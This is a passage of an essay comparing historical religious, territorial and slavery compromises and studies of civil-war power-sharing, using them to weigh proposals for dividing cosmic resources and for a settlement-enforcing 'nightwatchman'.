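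The Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618, killed at least 5 million people, about a fifth of the Empire's population. Wilson doesn't think the flaws in the Augsburg treaty made the war inevitable. The Habsburgs, the emperor's family, had started to reserve new posts in Bohemia for Catholics, and Protestant nobles there rebelled. But the dispute over church lands helped the war spread. Denmark had a stake in those lands and joined in 1625 because it feared the Habsburgs would seize them.

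The Peace of Westphalia ended the war in 1648 and corrected several of Augsburg's faults. Calvinists gained official recognition. In most of the Empire, each territory kept the public religion it had in 1624, even if its ruler later converted. This mattered because about fifty princes became Catholic over the next century. In the Empire's assembly, Catholics and Protestants negotiated religious questions as two blocs, so the larger could not outvote the smaller. In an essay on the book website Rorotoko, Wilson argues that the peace turned contests over absolute truth into disputes about particular rights, which courts could resolve.

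Westphalia also had guarantors, France and Sweden, with a treaty right to defend its terms. But France used its strength to take land from the Empire, including Strasbourg in 1681. Forethought's nightwatchman might likewise misuse the power it needs to protect a settlement.

The right to leave did help some people. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg expelled more than 20,000 Protestants without the three years' notice that Westphalia required. Most of them survived as a community because the king in Prussia offered them land. The Westphalian rules lasted until 1803, when the German princes, under pressure from Napoleon, divided up the church lands.

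### A minority that lost its fortresses

In 1598, after more than 30 years of civil war, Henry IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes. Catholicism remained the official religion, but French Protestants, known as Huguenots, gained civil rights and could worship in certain places. They also kept garrisons in dozens of towns, partly at the crown's expense, which made the king's promise easier to trust.

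After the Huguenots revolted in the 1620s, Cardinal Richelieu, the chief minister of Louis XIII, offered terms that let them keep their religion but took away their fortresses and political rights. From 1629 their safety depended on the goodwill of whoever was king. Louis XIV later began to persecute them and revoked the Edict of Nantes in 1685. He also forbade ordinary Huguenots to leave France, though perhaps 200,000 escaped.

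Realists would expect a group that can no longer fight to lose its share of a settlement. The Huguenots did lose theirs, but only 56 years after they could no longer fight, so a promise can outlast the balance of power that produced it. That was long enough for a generation to live in peace, but it would be a short time in a settlement meant to last millions of years.

### Separate lives in one country

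Groups can also live apart without dividing territory. In 1917 Dutch Catholics, Protestants, socialists and liberals settled a long dispute over schools and voting by giving religious schools the same public funding as state schools and giving all men the vote. For the next half century many Dutch people spent most of their lives inside a "pillar" with its own schools, newspapers, trade unions, broadcasters and political party, a system historians call pillarisation. No pillar had a majority, so their leaders had to bargain with each other. The system broke down from the 1960s, as people grew less religious and stopped caring which pillar their neighbours belonged to.

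The political scientist Arend Lijphart built a general theory of power-sharing on this case. He thought a deeply divided country could remain a stable democracy if all the main groups governed together, each could veto decisions that threatened its vital interests, each got public jobs and money in proportion to its size, and each ran its own affairs.

Donald Horowitz, another political scientist, objected that leaders who need votes only from their own group have little reason to be moderate. He preferred electoral rules that reward candidates for appealing to other groups. Brian Barry doubted that a method suited to churches and parties, whose leaders can speak for their members, would work for ethnic groups. The Dutch case can't settle these disputes, because the country had not been close to civil war and might have stayed peaceful anyway.

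In 1943 Lebanon's leaders agreed on a fixed ratio of six Christian members of parliament to five Muslim ones, based on a 1932 census. The Muslim population grew faster, but the ratio stayed the same. A civil war began in 1975, and the deal that helped end it gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats. Regional conflicts also contributed to the war, but Lebanon shows the danger of fixing shares by a count that soon goes out of date. Dividing galaxies by population could create the same problem.

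### Bargains at other people's expense

In 1494, Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which set a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Spain could claim non-Christian lands west of the line, and Portugal those to the east. The two countries were nearly equal at sea, and the pope later confirmed their treaty. It drew no line on the far side of the world, so when their ships met in the spice islands of what is now Indonesia, they had to negotiate a second line. In 1529, Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats to settle the dispute.

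Neither Spain nor Portugal could police the line they had agreed in the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas. Portuguese settlers moved far beyond it in Brazil, and in 1750 the two countries replaced it with borders based largely on who occupied what. France, England and the Netherlands had never accepted the line. The inhabitants of the divided lands lost the most, and nobody had consulted them.

Americans made a series of compromises over slavery. The Constitution of 1787 let southern states count three-fifths of their enslaved people when Congress allotted seats, although those people could not vote. In 1820 Congress admitted Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free one, and banned slavery in most of the remaining western territory north of a set line of latitude. Free and slave states had equal numbers in the Senate, so either side could block changes, and this kept the bargain in place.

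That balance ended in 1850, when California joined as a free state. In return, the South got a harsher law on escaped slaves, which required northern officials to help catch them and let marshals order bystanders to join in. Until then many northerners could treat slavery as something that happened elsewhere, but the new law made them take part in it. Congress repealed the line in 1854, and the southern states began to secede after Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860, partly because they feared the growing power of the North.

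The Missouri Compromise line lasted 34 years. From 1790 to 1860, the decades of compromise, the number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 to nearly 4 million. These deals fit Margalit's idea of a rotten compromise well, since each side made concessions to the other and enslaved people suffered for them.

### Claims put on hold

Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica in the 1950s, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze existing claims without accepting or rejecting them, forbade new ones, banned military activity, and gave the main parties the right to inspect one another's stations at any time. It has been in force since 1961. Nobody lives in Antarctica permanently, and until now nobody could have made much money there, so countries have had little incentive to break the treaty.

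The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is an example of an ex ante agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union were racing to the Moon, and neither could be sure of getting there first. Both gave up the right to claim it. The Americans landed two years later and kept their word, though they had no profitable use for the land.

Both treaties postponed the hardest question, as the Peace of Augsburg did with church lands. The Outer Space Treaty does not clearly settle who owns the resources a company extracts. A 2015 American law lets citizens own what they extract, and some other governments dispute that the treaty allows this. Any country can withdraw from the treaty on a year's notice. Postponing a dispute works best while what is disputed is worth little, so cheaper spaceflight will be the first serious test of the 1967 terms.

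### Comparing the settlements

| Settlement | Could the weaker side defend itself? | Could people leave? | Outside guarantor | Who paid without a say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augsburg, 1555–1618 | Yes | Yes, at a price | None | Calvinists and smaller sects |
| Westphalia, 1648–1803 | Yes | Yes | France and Sweden | Bohemian exiles, other faiths |
| Nantes, 1598–1685 | Until 1629 | Not after 1685 | None | Few outsiders |
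| Dutch pillars, 1917–1960s | Yes | Yes, with social costs | None | Few outsiders |
| Tordesillas, 1494–1750 | Yes | Inhabitants had no choice | The pope, weakly | Inhabitants of the divided lands |
| Missouri line, 1820–1854 | Until about 1850 | Enslaved people could not | None | Enslaved people |
| Antarctica, since 1959 | Claims are frozen | Nobody lives there permanently | None, but mutual inspection | Few so far |
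| Outer space, since 1967 | Claims are banned | Nobody lives there permanently | None | Perhaps later generations |

Settlements seem to last mainly when each side can block changes to them. The French and American settlements failed after one side lost that ability, while the Dutch and Westphalian ones lasted as long as each group kept it. An outside guarantor was not necessary, since several settlements held for decades without one. The option to leave did more to protect people than to preserve settlements. Salzburg's Protestants survived by leaving, but in the United States each escape from slavery further strained the bargain between the states.

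These are famous cases, and people remember settlements that lasted or ended dramatically. In France, at least half a dozen religious peaces collapsed before the Edict of Nantes, most within a few years. Including them all would make compromise look much more fragile.

### How long power-sharing lasts

Political scientists have tried to avoid this bias by counting both successful and failed civil war settlements. *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace* (Kane 2019), a review of such studies, cites a count of 216 agreements signed between 1975 and 2011, of which 58% stopped the violence for at least five years.

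Johnson, in *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection*, examined 168 pairs of governments and rebel groups that signed settlements between 1975 and 2015. In 43% of them, the fighting stopped within six months and did not resume for five years. Johnson explains the failures as a version of the problem of shifting power. Rebels who disarm become weaker, while the government keeps its army and usually wins the first election. Rebels who expect this do better to return to war while they still have troops.

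Permanent guarantees, such as reserved seats or a veto, can remove the danger that remains when a coalition ends with the first election. For an otherwise average conflict, Johnson's model predicts success 58% of the time without power-sharing, 22% with a temporary coalition and 94% with constitutional guarantees. Rwanda's temporary coalition of the early 1990s ended in genocide, while Burundi's later settlement gave its Tutsi minority a lasting veto in parliament, and the fighting between the signatories stopped. Only 22 of the 124 settlements in the data had such guarantees, so the 94% figure rests on few cases. The result is still a reason for caution about Forethought's advice to make new global institutions temporary, because interim terms may work badly when one party expects to be weaker by the time they expire.

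In *Building Bridges to Peace*, Mueller and Rauh (2022) estimated how power-sharing agreements affect violence. They note that violence continues after almost 90% of these agreements. But governments and rebels tend to sign them when violence is at its worst, so a simple comparison would make the agreements look harmful. After adjusting for this, Mueller and Rauh found that 440 agreements made violence 8% less frequent and 18% less intense on average. A later version, summarised in Economic Policy's *Power-sharing agreements*, compared countries with similar forecast risks and found much larger effects, with violence 20 percentage points less likely and battle deaths down by 60%. Both versions found that the agreements reduce violence, but the size of the estimates depends a great deal on method.

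The realist view that peace terms should match military strength has been harder to confirm. Thorsten Gromes studied 48 civil wars that ended between 1990 and 2009. In *How Can Sustainable Peace Be Achieved?*, an interview by the Frankfurt peace research institute PRIF, he says peace was more stable when each side's political gains matched its military strength, but the link was weaker than he had expected. Peace agreements lasted at least as well as outright victories, which is evidence against the idea that only conquest brings lasting order.

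Evidence on guarantors is mixed. Kane reviews several studies in which outside security guarantees made peace last longer, and larger forces helped more than promises did. Johnson found no consistent effect from peacekeeping clauses once the analysis included the type of power-sharing. Gromes found that peacekeepers never preserved peace under the most difficult conditions, where a guarantor would be most useful.

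Cederman and his colleagues found in *Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict* that regional self-government helps prevent conflict in places that have had none. After a war, it may come too late and not be enough unless the groups also share power at the centre. If the same holds for cosmic resources, groups should agree on separate territories before any fighting starts.

Power-sharing can also move violence instead of ending it. *Peace for Our Time* argues that it calms only the armed groups that sign the deal. *Territorial Autonomy and the Tradeoff between Civil and Communal Violence* warns that self-government can start new fights over who controls the region. Granting a galaxy to one faction might similarly end a conflict between galaxies but start a new one within that galaxy.

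### Settlements that people could undo

All these parties shared one planet, where a king could send an army within months and refugees could walk to the next state. Both would be much harder between galaxies, so past settlements are weak evidence about whether separated groups would keep their promises. Most of the statistical studies also count five years without fighting as success, but a message to the nearest star and back would take more than eight years.

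None of the parties could make their terms permanent either. Augsburg's negotiators wanted their peace to last forever if the churches never reunited, but they could not bind later generations, and millions of people died in Germany as a result. In the United States, the same weakness allowed slavery to end, after a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. If a machine like the one Forethought imagines had faithfully enforced the Missouri line from 1820, slavery might still be legal south of it.
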